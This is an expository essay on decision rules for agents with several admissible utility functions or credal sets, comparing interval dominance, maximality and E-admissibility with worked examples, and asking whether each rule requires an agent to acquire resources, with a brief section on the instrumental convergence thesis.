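# Decision rules for agents with several admissible utility functions, and when they favour acquiring resources

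## Agents with more than one admissible utility function

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when it may not know how each will turn out. The standard account describes the agent by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it, and a probability function, which assigns each state of the world a number for how likely the agent considers it. For some agents, such as a person torn between two careers or a committee whose members disagree, a set of utility functions may be a better description than any single one.

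A set of utility functions can together represent what an agent values. Its members are the agent's admissible utility functions, and none is more correct than the others. A set of probability functions can represent an agent's beliefs in the same way, and is then called a credal set.

An agent with one utility function chooses the option with the highest utility, but an agent with several needs a further rule to make a choice, and there are several candidates. The rule can affect whether the agent favours acquiring resources such as money, energy and tools, which many writers expect almost any capable agent to want.

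### Expected utility and incomplete preferences

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 0.3 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.7 chance of an outcome worth 2 has an expected utility of 3 + 1.4 = 4.4, and an expected-utility maximiser prefers it to any option with a lower expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, derived expected-utility maximisation from axioms about preference. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, point out that both derivations assume completeness, the axiom that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.

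In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He objected that it fails as a description of real people and is also hard to accept as a demand of rationality. Lederman (2023) quotes the passage at length in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*.

*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, describes someone who has no preference between going bowling and having a picnic. If the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents, the picnic becomes slightly worse, yet the person may still have no preference between it and bowling. Someone exactly indifferent between the two would now prefer bowling, because even a small change in value breaks an exact tie. The same pattern occurs in more important choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*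 recounts Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, for whom a slightly improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one.

An agent is insensitive to mild sweetening, in Hare's (2010) term, if it has no preference between A and B, prefers a sweetened A+ to A, and still has no preference between A+ and B. *Parity, prospects, and predominance* (Doody 2019) gives a short proof that no single utility function can represent these preferences. Suppose a function u did, with u(A) = r. The agent does not prefer A to B, so u(B) cannot be less than r. It does not prefer B to A, so u(B) cannot be more than r. Therefore u(B) = r. But the agent prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) is greater than r, and u ranks A+ above B even though the agent has no preference between them.

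Some philosophers deny that the attitude is what it seems. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers have a definite order of value, but people cannot tell what it is. On another, which John Broome defends, "better than" is vague, like "bald", and it is indeterminate which career is better. On the first view, a person could assign a probability to each candidate ranking and, given a common scale, maximise the weighted average, which gives them a single utility function again. The second view offers no such easy reduction, because the different ways of making a vague ranking precise look much like a set of admissible utility functions.

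Bales and colleagues also argue that incompleteness should be allowed because there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and keeping coherent preferences over all of them may take more computation than any finite agent has.

There is also experimental evidence for incomplete preferences, but its strength depends on what one means by a preference. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which people compared two programmes for a polluted beach: a complete clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When the researchers asked 104 people to choose directly, 48% chose the complete clean-up. They asked another 170 people to name the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up. If a preference must survive irrelevant changes in how the question is put, many of these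 people had no preference between the programmes. But if a preference is whatever a person picks when forced to choose, incompleteness could never show up in choices.

### Representing the agent by a set

The usual remedy is to drop the completeness axiom, keep the others, and represent the agent's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. An agent strictly prefers X to Y when every admissible function gives X the higher expected utility. When the functions rank X and Y differently, the agent has no preference between them. In the picnic case, some admissible functions rank the picnic well above bowling and others rank it well below. Losing ten cents slightly lowers utility on every function, so the agent prefers the cheaper picnic to the more expensive one. But ten cents is too little to change any function's ranking of the picnic against bowling, so the agent has no preference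 between bowling and either picnic.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, show that this is more than a convenient picture. Under mild conditions on the range of prizes, any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness have a representation of this kind. For some set U of utility functions, X is at least as good as Y exactly when

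Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

where p and q are the probabilities that X and Y give to each outcome x. Their result concerns weak preference ("at least as good as"), from which one can also define a slightly looser strict preference that tolerates ties by some functions. The stricter reading, on which every function must put X above Y, is the one in use here. The two readings part company only where some function scores the options exactly equal.

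Beliefs can be unsettled as well as values. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes four forms that the representation can take:

- a credal set with one utility function, the usual form in robust Bayesian statistics, which looks for conclusions that hold across a range of probabilities;
- a set of utility functions with one probability function;
- a credal set and a set of utility functions, with every probability function free to combine with every utility function;
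- a set of probability-utility pairs, in which particular beliefs go with particular values.

In Truman Bewley's well-known version of the credal-set form, an agent prefers one act to another when the first has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) takes this version as a benchmark. Sets of probability-utility pairs suit a group whose members each have their own beliefs and values, and *A representation of partially ordered preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) supplies axioms for such sets. Here too, strict preference means higher expected utility under every pair in the set.

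Nau notes that sets of probabilities alone, or of utilities alone, are typically convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members, but sets of probability-utility pairs typically are not convex and may even be disconnected. This is because each pair fixes the expected utility of getting an outcome in a state as probability times utility, and the average of two such products is not generally the product of a single probability function and a single utility function.

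A set of utility functions can also hold more information than the pairwise preferences it generates. Doody illustrates this with three desserts. Apple pie is the most delicious and the least healthy, a bowl of blueberries is the healthiest and the least delicious, and a cantaloupe cake is slightly more delicious than the blueberries and slightly healthier than the pie. Someone unsure how to weigh health against taste may have no preference between any two of them. Yet there may be no admissible weighting that ranks the cake above both of the others. The pairwise preferences omit this difference between the cake and the other two desserts.

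Two objections target the independence axiom, which the standard representation keeps. Independence means that a preference for X over Y carries over when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Lederman imagines a consumer with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. Suppose the admissible functions value an apple at a and an orange at 1 − a, with a anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Gaining four apples for two oranges is then worth 6a − 2, which ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, so the consumer has no preference between that trade and not trading. The same is true of gaining four oranges for two apples. But a fair coin flip between the two trades has an expected value of exactly 1 under every function, so the consumer strictly prefers the flip to not trading, despite preferring neither trade to not trading. Lederman finds this implausible and develops a theory that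 avoids it by giving up independence. The argument for the coin flip is that every admissible function favours it in advance, and that a consumer who took a hundred such flips could expect to gain about a hundred apples and a hundred oranges.

Hill's objection to the standard representation concerns belief. A person has seen fifteen draws from an urn, nine of them black, and is willing to risk $10 to win $15 on black. The same person may have no preference about risking $1 million to win $1.5 million. If the person values money linearly, no credal set can represent both attitudes, since both bets are favourable exactly when the probability of black exceeds 0.4. In Hill's model, the beliefs an agent may rely on depend on how much is at stake. These objections are serious, but most of the literature on choosing with sets still uses the standard representation.

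### Why resources have seemed special

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that sufficiently powerful AI systems will want space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count if no other action had higher expected utility.

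Like that last example, much of the argument is about expected-utility maximisers. Omohundro held that an agent must behave as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines convergent goals by what a randomly generated expected-utility maximiser is likely to choose.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain means would help to realise a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. Thorstad notes that many arguments from the first to the second assume an agent that optimises its goals, often by maximising expected utility. He sets that assumption aside and objects instead that agents have many goals and will not sacrifice all the others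 to one. For example, he would find money useful but would not rob a bank to get it.

An agent with many goals can still have a single utility function. For example, a person who cares about money, fairness and the welfare of others has one utility function if they have settled how much of each they would trade for the others. If they haven't settled this, more than one utility function is admissible, and we need a decision rule other than plain maximisation to infer from a resource's usefulness that the person will pursue it.

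### Required, permitted and forbidden

The options available in one choice form a menu. A decision rule forbids some of these options and permits the rest, and it requires an option if that is the only one it permits. With a single utility function, a rule permits several options only when they tie for first place. With a set of functions, it can permit several without a tie, and the main rules (interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility, maximin and its relatives) differ in how many they permit.

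Whether a rule favours acquiring resources also depends on what counts as acquiring them. Raz's agent, who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, could encounter at least three kinds of gain.

A plan specifies in advance what the agent will do at every later choice, and a bonus is a resource gain added to a plan the agent could follow anyway. If the law school offers the same place with a bursary, the bursary is a bonus provided it makes the legal career more valuable according to every admissible utility function. A bursary that required its holder to give up music might not meet this condition. The person prefers law with the bursary to law without it, but may still have no preference between law with the bursary and the clarinet.

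A generic resource is a separate option that is moderately good by every admissible function but best by none of the original ones, meaning the functions one starts with before adding any averages of them. Suppose the person could take a well-paid warehouse job instead of either course. The savings would be of some use to both a future lawyer and a future musician, but a function that favours law ranks the law course first, and one that favours music ranks the conservatoire first. Unlike the bursary, the job requires giving up both courses.

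An open position is one that keeps several later options available, perhaps at a cost. For example, the person might pay deposits to hold places at both the law school and the conservatoire for a year. This leaves them with less money, so an open position can reduce someone's resources in the ordinary sense and still count as a gain in the sense that interests people who write about power.

### An example with two plans and a resource

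One small example can carry the comparison of rules. It adapts a three-option case that Teddy Seidenfeld devised for sets of probabilities. Let u1 and u2 be two utility functions on a common scale from 0 to 1. Plan A is worth 1 by u1 and 0 by u2, plan B is worth 0 by u1 and 1 by u2, and a generic resource R is worth r by both. The agent's admissible functions are the weighted averages

w × u1 + (1 − w) × u2, with w anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

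The function with weight w therefore assigns a value of w to plan A, 1 − w to plan B, and r to R. The set excludes u1 and u2 themselves, since the agent gives some weight to each side.

| Weight w on u1 | Plan A | Plan B | Resource R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | r |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | r |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | r |

The interesting values of r lie between 0.25 and 0.75, where the two original utility functions each rank R above one plan and below the other. The set is convex because it includes every weighted average of those two functions, which are its endpoints. Their common scale is also an assumption. Multiplying u2 alone by ten would leave the preferences it represents unchanged but would change every average in the set.

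The agent has no preference between A and B, since A has the higher utility when w is above 0.5 and B has the higher utility when w is below 0.5. Adding a bonus worth 0.1 under every function turns A into A+, which has a value of w + 0.1. At w = 0.25, A+ is worth 0.35 and B is worth 0.75, so the agent still has no preference between them. The bonus would have to exceed 0.5 for A+ to be worth more than B under every function. The agent also has no preference between R and either plan for any r strictly between 0.25 and 0.75.

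The same numbers apply to an agent with a single utility function but imprecise beliefs. Let w be the probability of some event, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 across the agent's credal set. Plan A then yields one unit of utility if the event happens, plan B yields one unit if it does not, and R yields r either way.

An open position is harder to fit into the table. Suppose the agent can keep both A and B available until later, at a loss of c on the same scale. Under the function with weight w, the position is worth w − c if the agent later follows A, and 1 − w − c if it follows B. So even under a single admissible function, the position has no definite value until we specify how the agent will make the later choice.

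## Interval dominance and maximality: rejecting only what is beaten

An agent whose admissible utility functions disagree can still reject an option that is plainly worse than another on the menu. Interval dominance and maximality both reject only these options, but they define "plainly worse" differently.

Let u(X) be the expected utility of option X under an admissible function u. Across the set, u(X) runs from a lowest value L(X) to a highest value H(X). Interval dominance rules out X if the menu contains an option Y with

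H(X) < L(Y).

Maximality rules out X if the menu contains an option Y with

u(X) < u(Y) for every u in the set.

For an agent with a credal set, u(X) becomes the expected utility of X under one of the probability functions in the set, and nothing else changes. Most of the literature is about credal sets. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) state their results on maximality for precise utilities but expect them to extend to imprecise ones. In *Nonlinear Desirability Theory*, Miranda and Zaffalon (2022) describe their earlier work on handling sets of probabilities and utilities in one framework.

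Maximality always compares two options by the same function, whereas interval dominance can compare them by different ones. Denœux (2019) points out in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* that Y dominates X in the interval sense only if Y's lowest value across the functions in the set exceeds X's highest. In a committee, the lowest rating any member gives Y would have to exceed the highest rating any member gives X.

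### Six bets on a coin

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the rules on a small problem. The agent must choose one of six bets on a coin, knowing only that the chance of heads, p, lies between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 | 2.88 |
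| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Interval dominance rejects every option whose highest value is below the largest number in the "Lowest" column. That number is 2.35, from option 5. Only option 4 has a highest value below 2.35, so the rule keeps options 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.

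Maximality also rejects option 4, since option 5 is better at every admissible p. It rejects option 6 too, because option 1 is better by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is at least 0.02 when p is at most 0.70. Under interval dominance, option 1 does not beat option 6, since option 6 can be worth as much as 2.78 and option 1 as little as 1.12, even though those values occur at opposite ends of the range of p. Maximality therefore keeps options 1, 2, 3 and 5.

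E-admissibility permits an option only if it is best in the menu by at least one function in the set, which leaves options 1, 2 and 3. Option 5 is never best, because option 2 is better whenever p is below 0.4125 and option 3 is better whenever p is above 0.35. But neither is better than option 5 across the whole range, so maximality permits option 5. It is the option on this menu most like a generic resource, since it is moderately good however the coin lands.

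### How the rules nest

The three lists in the coin problem are nested, and Troffaes proves that this holds in general. Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance.

Suppose X is best in the menu under some function u. Then no other option is better than X under u, so no other option is better than X under every function, and maximality permits X.

Now suppose that maximality permits X, and take any other option Y. Since Y does not beat X by every function, there is some function u with u(Y) ≤ u(X). The lowest value of Y cannot be more than u(Y), and the highest value of X cannot be less than u(X), so

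L(Y) ≤ u(Y) ≤ u(X) ≤ H(X).

So L(Y) is not above H(X), and Y does not rule out X under interval dominance. Since Y could be any option, no option rules out X.

The theorem also covers maximin, which chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. If Y were better than X according to every function, Y's lowest value would be higher than X's, so maximin would not choose X. A maximin choice is therefore always maximal, but in the coin problem maximin chooses option 5, which is not E-admissible.

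If interval dominance requires acquiring a resource, then so do maximality, E-admissibility and maximin, because they permit only options that interval dominance also permits. If E-admissibility permits acquiring a resource, then so do maximality and interval dominance. Neither converse holds, so maximality might permit acquiring a resource when E-admissibility forbids it.

### The case for maximality

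Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley are the rule's best-known defenders, and Bradley and Steele call it Sen-Walley maximality. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option is better than. The two coincide when the ranking is complete, but an incomplete ranking may have no optimal option, in which case an agent can still choose a maximal one.

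In Sen's example, a man named Ashraf can stop terrorists either from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After careful thought, he does not judge either choice to be at least as good as the other. Sen insists that good reasoning can end there, and that this need not be a sign of laziness. Ashraf can still rank many other options. For instance, he would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria. He can also still act, since saving either the city or the people is better than standing by.

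Sometimes a gap in a ranking is temporary, and more information or reflection would close it. Sen thinks maximality is right in these cases too. Buridan's ass starved because it could not tell which of two haystacks was better. One probably was, but either was better than starving, so the ass had reason enough to go to either.

Denœux explains that, in Walley's theory, an agent strictly prefers X to Y when it would pay a positive price to have X instead of Y. An agent facing the six bets would pay up to 0.02 to exchange option 6 for option 1, because the exchange is worth at least that much at every admissible p. It would not be sure to recover any positive price it paid to exchange option 5 for option 3. On this reading, maximality rejects an option only when the agent would pay to exchange it for some particular alternative.

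Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives what may be the tidiest argument for maximality. He assumes that if every function in the set ranks X above Y, the agent should prefer X. Any rule that satisfies this assumption and bases choices on pairwise preferences must either be maximality or make the agent prefer X to Y in some cases where the functions disagree. Maximin adds such a preference in the coin problem, where it ranks option 5 above option 3 although option 3 is better at most values of p. Interval dominance adds no such preferences, but it violates the assumption, as it did when it kept option 6.

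Bradley and Steele find maximality plausible for a similar reason: it "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none". They also call it the most permissive rule under consideration, because they would consider a rule seriously flawed if it permitted an option when a dominating one was available. Interval dominance is flawed by their standard, since it is more permissive than maximality and can permit such options.

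### The case for interval dominance

The main argument for interval dominance is speed. Troffaes notes that with n options it requires 2n evaluations, a lowest and a highest value for each option, while maximality requires n² − n, one for each ordered pair. That is 12 against 30 for the six bets, and 2,000 against 999,000 for a thousand options. Each evaluation may involve solving an optimisation problem.

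Since every maximal option survives interval dominance, an agent can use interval dominance as a quick first pass and then apply maximality to the options that remain. In tests reported in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019), this first pass sped up two of the algorithms for finding maximal options, especially when it could discard many options, but did not help two others. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) shows that the first pass can either calculate the highest of the options' lowest values exactly, which takes longer at the start but leaves fewer comparisons, or begin comparing with a rough figure.

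Interval dominance can lose its speed advantage when an agent has a long series of choices to make. Dynamic programming solves such problems by working backwards from the last choice, which is exponentially faster than checking every plan. Troffaes points out that dynamic programming does not work with interval dominance, so he prefers the other rules in such cases.

A second argument for interval dominance applies when the agent doesn't know how the options' values are related. Suppose an adviser reports only that one option is worth between 0.35 and 0.85 and another between 0.25 and 0.75. The first could then be worth 0.35 and the second 0.75. If every such combination is possible, maximality and interval dominance reject the same options, so the agent may as well use interval dominance, which takes less computation. A similar situation arises in health economics, where analysts often do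 not know how the uncertain inputs to a model depend on one another. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) offers both rules, along with maximin, for choosing between strategies in that situation, and bases the choice of rule on the decision-maker's tolerance for ambiguity.

An agent that has its whole set of utility functions knows more than this, but interval dominance does not use the extra information. In Denœux's investment example, interval dominance rejects none of the four stocks, while maximality rejects two.

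### When a resource replaces the plans

In the example with two plans and a resource, plan A is worth w and plan B is worth 1 − w, so the value of each plan ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The generic resource R is worth r under every admissible utility function.

When an option has the same value by every function, the two rules cannot disagree about any comparison that involves it. For R to beat plan A by every function, r must be above A's highest value, which is also what interval dominance demands. The verdicts on R are therefore the same under both rules:

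- If r is below 0.25, both plans beat R by every function, and the rules forbid R.
- If r is between 0.25 and 0.75 inclusive, neither plan beats R by every function and R does not beat either of them, so the rules permit all three options.
- If r is above 0.75, R beats both plans by every function, and the rules require it.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use the same case in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, with r = 0.4 and beliefs in place of values. They find that maximality permits all three options.

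The middle band is wider when the agent is less settled about w. If w ran only from 0.4 to 0.6, the rules would forbid R below 0.4 and require it above 0.6. If w ran from 0 to 1, they would permit R at every r between 0 and 1 but never require it. A single function with w = 0.5 gives a single threshold at r = 0.5. Troffaes notes that under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility alike, fewer options survive when the set is smaller. Adding functions to the set can turn a requirement or a prohibition into a permission, but never the reverse.

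Adding plans to the menu can stop the rules from requiring R, but it will not lead them to forbid R as long as each new plan is worse than R by at least one admissible function. Suppose r = 0.8, so that the rules require R, and a new plan appears that one admissible function values at 0.9. R no longer beats every other plan by every function, so the rules now permit the new plan as well. On a long menu of specialised plans, where each admissible function ranks a different plan highest, the rules therefore usually permit the agent either to take a generic resource or to leave it. The resource can be useful by every function and still not be required, because maximality requires it only if it is more useful than the particular plan the agent would give up.

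### When a resource comes on top of a plan

An agent can take a bonus without giving up its plan. Let A+ be plan A plus a bonus that every utility function values at d, so A+ is worth w + d.

Maximality requires choosing A+ over A for any positive d, since A+ is better by d under every function. Interval dominance compares the lowest value of A+, 0.25 + d, with the highest value of A, 0.75, which come from different functions. It therefore rejects A only when d exceeds 0.5, the width of A's range. If the bonus is 0.1, interval dominance permits an agent to choose A even though every admissible function favours A+. For sets of utility functions, the comparison also assumes that the functions share a common scale.

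The same bonus does much less against plan B. As before, d must exceed 0.5 for A+ to be worth more than B by every function, so maximality requires A+ over B only above that figure. Interval dominance has the same threshold here, because the function that gives A+ its lowest value is also the one that gives B its highest. With a bonus of 0.1 on either plan, the two rules give these verdicts:

| Menu | Interval dominance permits | Maximality permits |
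|---|---|---|
| A, A+ | A, A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+, B | A+, B |
| A, B, A+ | A, B, A+ | A+, B |
| A, B, A+, B+ | A, B, A+, B+ | A+, B+ |

For the person choosing between law and the clarinet, the law school's bursary therefore rules out only law without the bursary. If the conservatoire offers a bursary too, maximality requires the person to take one of the two bursaries. However unsettled their values are, we can then predict that they will end up with more money, but not which career they will follow.

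In the third row of the table, maximality permits both A and B when they are the only options, but once A+ is added it forbids A and still permits B. Mogensen notes that maximality therefore violates expansion consistency, the principle that if two options are both permissible in a small menu, then a larger menu must permit both or neither. The principle makes sense if two options are both permissible only when they are equally good. But an agent that is insensitive to mild sweetening does not regard A and B as equally good, and adding A+ gives it a reason to reject A but not B. In *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray gives the example of choosing between saving a life, winning a prize and winning a larger prize. Someone who cannot rank saving a life against either prize has no optimal option, but saving the life and winning the larger prize are both maximal, while winning the smaller prize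 is not.

A defender of interval dominance can fix part of this problem by first removing every option that yields no more than some other option in any state and less in at least one, as Troffaes does before applying any of the rules. If a bonus adds something in every state, this filter removes the plan without the bonus. But many worthwhile gains come with a small loss in some state. Moving from option 6 to option 1 in the coin problem loses 0.1 on heads and gains 0.3 on tails. Every admissible probability favours the move, yet the filter does not remove option 6, and interval dominance still permits it. Maximality is the better guide to bonuses, and the computation it requires is the only good reason for an agent with a known set of functions to use interval dominance instead.

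### Does maximality permit too much?

Maximality is still very permissive, and critics have objected to it for that reason. *A note against the maximality rule* considers someone whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Supporting a pause looks best at 0.65 and worst at 0.45, so maximality permits supporting it, opposing it, or doing neither.

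Mogensen's own application of maximality is just as permissive. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that the long-run effects of either gift matter far more than the immediate ones and are very hard to predict. For example, saving children's lives may raise or lower the future population, and either change could be good or bad. If the evidence is this unclear, a reasonable credal set will contain some function that favours Make-A-Wish, despite its smaller immediate benefit per dollar, and maximality permits giving to either. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the set must be so wide and relies partly on intuition for that step.

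One reply is that the rule accurately reflects the agent's attitudes, and that people who dislike the answer should examine the rule's inputs. *Should you go with your best guess?* gives this reply for cases like Mogensen's. It grants that the range of permitted actions is counterintuitive, but suggests that the problem comes from trying to weigh every consequence for everyone, not from the decision rule. The same reply works for Sen's Ashraf, because a rule that told him to save the city would add a judgement that he has considered and does not hold.

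*A note against the maximality rule* also objects that maximality uses only the most extreme members of the set. This is true of the two-plan example. The difference in value between any two of its options changes at a constant rate as w changes, so an option that is ahead at both 0.25 and 0.75 is ahead everywhere in between. Maximality would therefore give the same verdicts if the functions at 0.25 and 0.75 were the only admissible ones. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the functions in between carry information that ought to affect the choice. A participant in the discussion of *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* thinks this possibility is worth exploring, and doubts that anyone has shown maximality to be the most plausible rule.

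The note's further claim that maximality gives the same result as a single probability at exactly even odds is too strong, though. An agent at exactly w = 0.5 would be indifferent between A and B, so a bonus of 0.1 on A would make it prefer A. Under maximality, B would still be permitted after the bonus.

A more troubling complaint is that maximality can permit an option that none of the agent's functions ranks best. R is such an option when r = 0.4, because one of the two plans is worth at least 0.5 whatever w is. Every admissible function therefore ranks at least one plan above R, though not always the same one. The appeal to accuracy is weaker here, since the agent's values do imply that R is not the best choice.

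A defender can answer that "choose something else" is no use as advice until it names the alternative. By the function with w = 0.25, switching from R to plan A would lose 0.15, and by the function with w = 0.75, so would switching to plan B. But the agent could toss a fair coin and follow A on heads and B on tails. By the function with weight w, the toss is worth

0.5 × w + 0.5 × (1 − w) = 0.5,

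which is better than R by every function. Troffaes makes the same point about option 5 in the coin problem. Choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 is worth 2.4 whatever the chance of heads, and option 5 is worth only 2.35. Troffaes concludes that we should perhaps not count option 5 as optimal.

How damaging this is depends on whether the menu includes the toss. If it does, maximality forbids R whenever r is below 0.5 and permits it only from 0.5 to 0.75, and interval dominance does the same. Once the menu includes every random mixture of its options, maximality and E-admissibility coincide for a closed convex set of utility functions, so the complaint no longer applies. If the agent has no way to randomise, the defender's answer stands, because every alternative the agent could choose is worse than R by some admissible function. If the agent could toss a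 coin but the menu as described omits that option, it seems better to blame the description than the rule.

Even this argument assumes that every function values a coin toss between two plans at the average of their values, and that the agent should care about this average. Lederman's example of a consumer shows why some people doubt this. The consumer is supposed to prefer a coin flip between two trades to not trading, without preferring either trade to not trading. Anyone who rejects the independence axiom for Lederman's reasons has less reason to think that the toss discredits R.

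*Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* calculates how much expected utility an agent can lose by following a permissive rule. The agent thinks the first of two possible states has a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. It expects to choose between three options with whole-number payoffs, and every such choice is equally likely. When its rule permits more than one option, it picks among them at random. By every probability in the set, following maximality has a lower expected utility than maximising expected utility with a probability of 0.35. Interval dominance does worse, as even its highest expected utility is below the lowest for the 0.35 method. An agent that used either rule to choose between decision rules would therefore reject the rule it was using.

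The loss comes from picking at random. Whatever the 0.35 method chooses is best by an admissible function, so maximality permits it too, and an agent could follow both at once. Picking at random is also odd when R is still permitted at r = 0.4. Choosing at random among A, B and R is worth about 0.47 by every function, less than the 0.5 from a coin toss between A and B. An agent that can choose at random among all three can also toss a coin between A and B, and if that toss were one of its options, maximality would forbid R.

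## E-admissibility: an option must be best by some admissible function

E-admissibility permits an option only if at least one admissible function ranks it best, or tied for best, in the menu. The "E" stands for "expectation". Isaac Levi proposed the rule in 1974 and defended it against both maximality and maximin in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999).

Suppose that an agent's beliefs and values are both unsettled, and that a set S of probability-utility pairs represents them. E-admissibility permits an option X if S contains a pair (p, u) such that

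E(X) ≥ E(Y) for every option Y in the menu,

where E(X) is the expected utility of X, with probabilities from p and utilities from u. The permitted options are therefore the union of the best options under each pair, as *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) describes them.

If only the agent's values are unsettled, the two rules differ in the order of two phrases:

- E-admissibility permits X if there is some function u such that, for every Y, u(X) ≥ u(Y).
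- Maximality permits X if, for every Y, there is some function u such that u(X) ≥ u(Y).

E-admissibility permits X only if a single function ranks it at least as high as every alternative. Under maximality, one function can rank X above the first alternative and a different function can rank it above the second.

Levi assumes that the set of probability functions and the set of utility functions are each convex, and that every probability function may combine with every utility function. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, apply E-admissibility to any set of probability-utility pairs, convex or not. This difference matters a good deal for when the rule favours acquiring resources.

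### Levi's case for the rule

According to Levi, an undecided agent may evaluate its options with any function it has not ruled out. An option remains a candidate if at least one of these functions ranks it best. If none does, every function the agent takes seriously ranks something else higher, so the option is inadmissible even if it comes second on all of them. Levi compares choosing such an option to judging a claim true after ruling it out as impossible.

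Levi illustrates the argument with two gambles on which of two states, H1 or H2, is actual. The first gamble wins $55 under H1 and loses $45 under H2, and the second does the reverse. The agent can also decline both. The agent values money linearly, and every probability x of H1 from 0 to 1 is admissible. The first gamble is worth 100x − 45 dollars and the second 55 − 100x. Declining is best only if x is at most 0.45 and also at least 0.55, which is impossible, so E-admissibility forbids declining. Levi notes that someone who believed that a single value of x was correct, but did not know which, could reach the same conclusion.

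If each gamble instead pays $10 less in both states, declining is best whenever x lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so E-admissibility permits all three options. Maximality permits all three in both versions, because no option is better than another under every admissible probability. Yet the $10 seems relevant, because a fair coin toss between the two gambles has an expected gain of $5 in the first version and an expected loss of $5 in the second, whichever state is actual.

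Levi also points out that maximality ignores which rankings of the menu the admissible probabilities generate. An option is maximal exactly when it comes first in at least one complete ranking that is consistent with the agent's definite pairwise preferences. In the first version of the gambles, some of these rankings put declining first, but no admissible probability generates a ranking that does. Maximality therefore permits declining on the basis of rankings that the agent's own beliefs rule out. Doody's cantaloupe cake is likewise maximal, although no admissible weighting ranks it first.

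Levi objects to maximin because "maximiners mandate what maximalists allow." The lowest expected value of each gamble is −$45 and that of declining is $0, so maximin requires the agent to decline, even though no admissible function ranks declining best. Levi does not object to using worst cases to choose among options that are already E-admissible.

His argument is most persuasive when the functions are different ways one agent might settle its own conflict. Whichever function the agent settled on, it would reject an option that is best by none of them, so it can reject that option now. The argument is weaker for a committee whose members will never agree. A member who loses the vote may well prefer a compromise that is nobody's first choice to the winner's favourite, and E-admissibility gives no weight to that preference.

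### Why pairwise comparisons are not enough

In the two-plan example, where plan A is worth w and plan B is worth 1 − w, suppose the generic resource R is worth 0.4. If the menu contains only A and R, E-admissibility permits both, since R is better when w is below 0.4. It also permits both if the menu contains only B and R, since R is better when w is above 0.6. If the menu contains all three, E-admissibility forbids R, because one of the plans is worth at least 0.5 whatever w is.

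E-admissibility therefore violates Sen's property γ, which requires that an option permissible in each of several menus also be permissible in the menu that combines them. Maximality satisfies this property. Levi does not consider the violation irrational. Permitting R in a choice against A means only that some admissible function ranks R above A. The functions that do so have a low w and rank B higher still, so none of them ranks R best once B is available.

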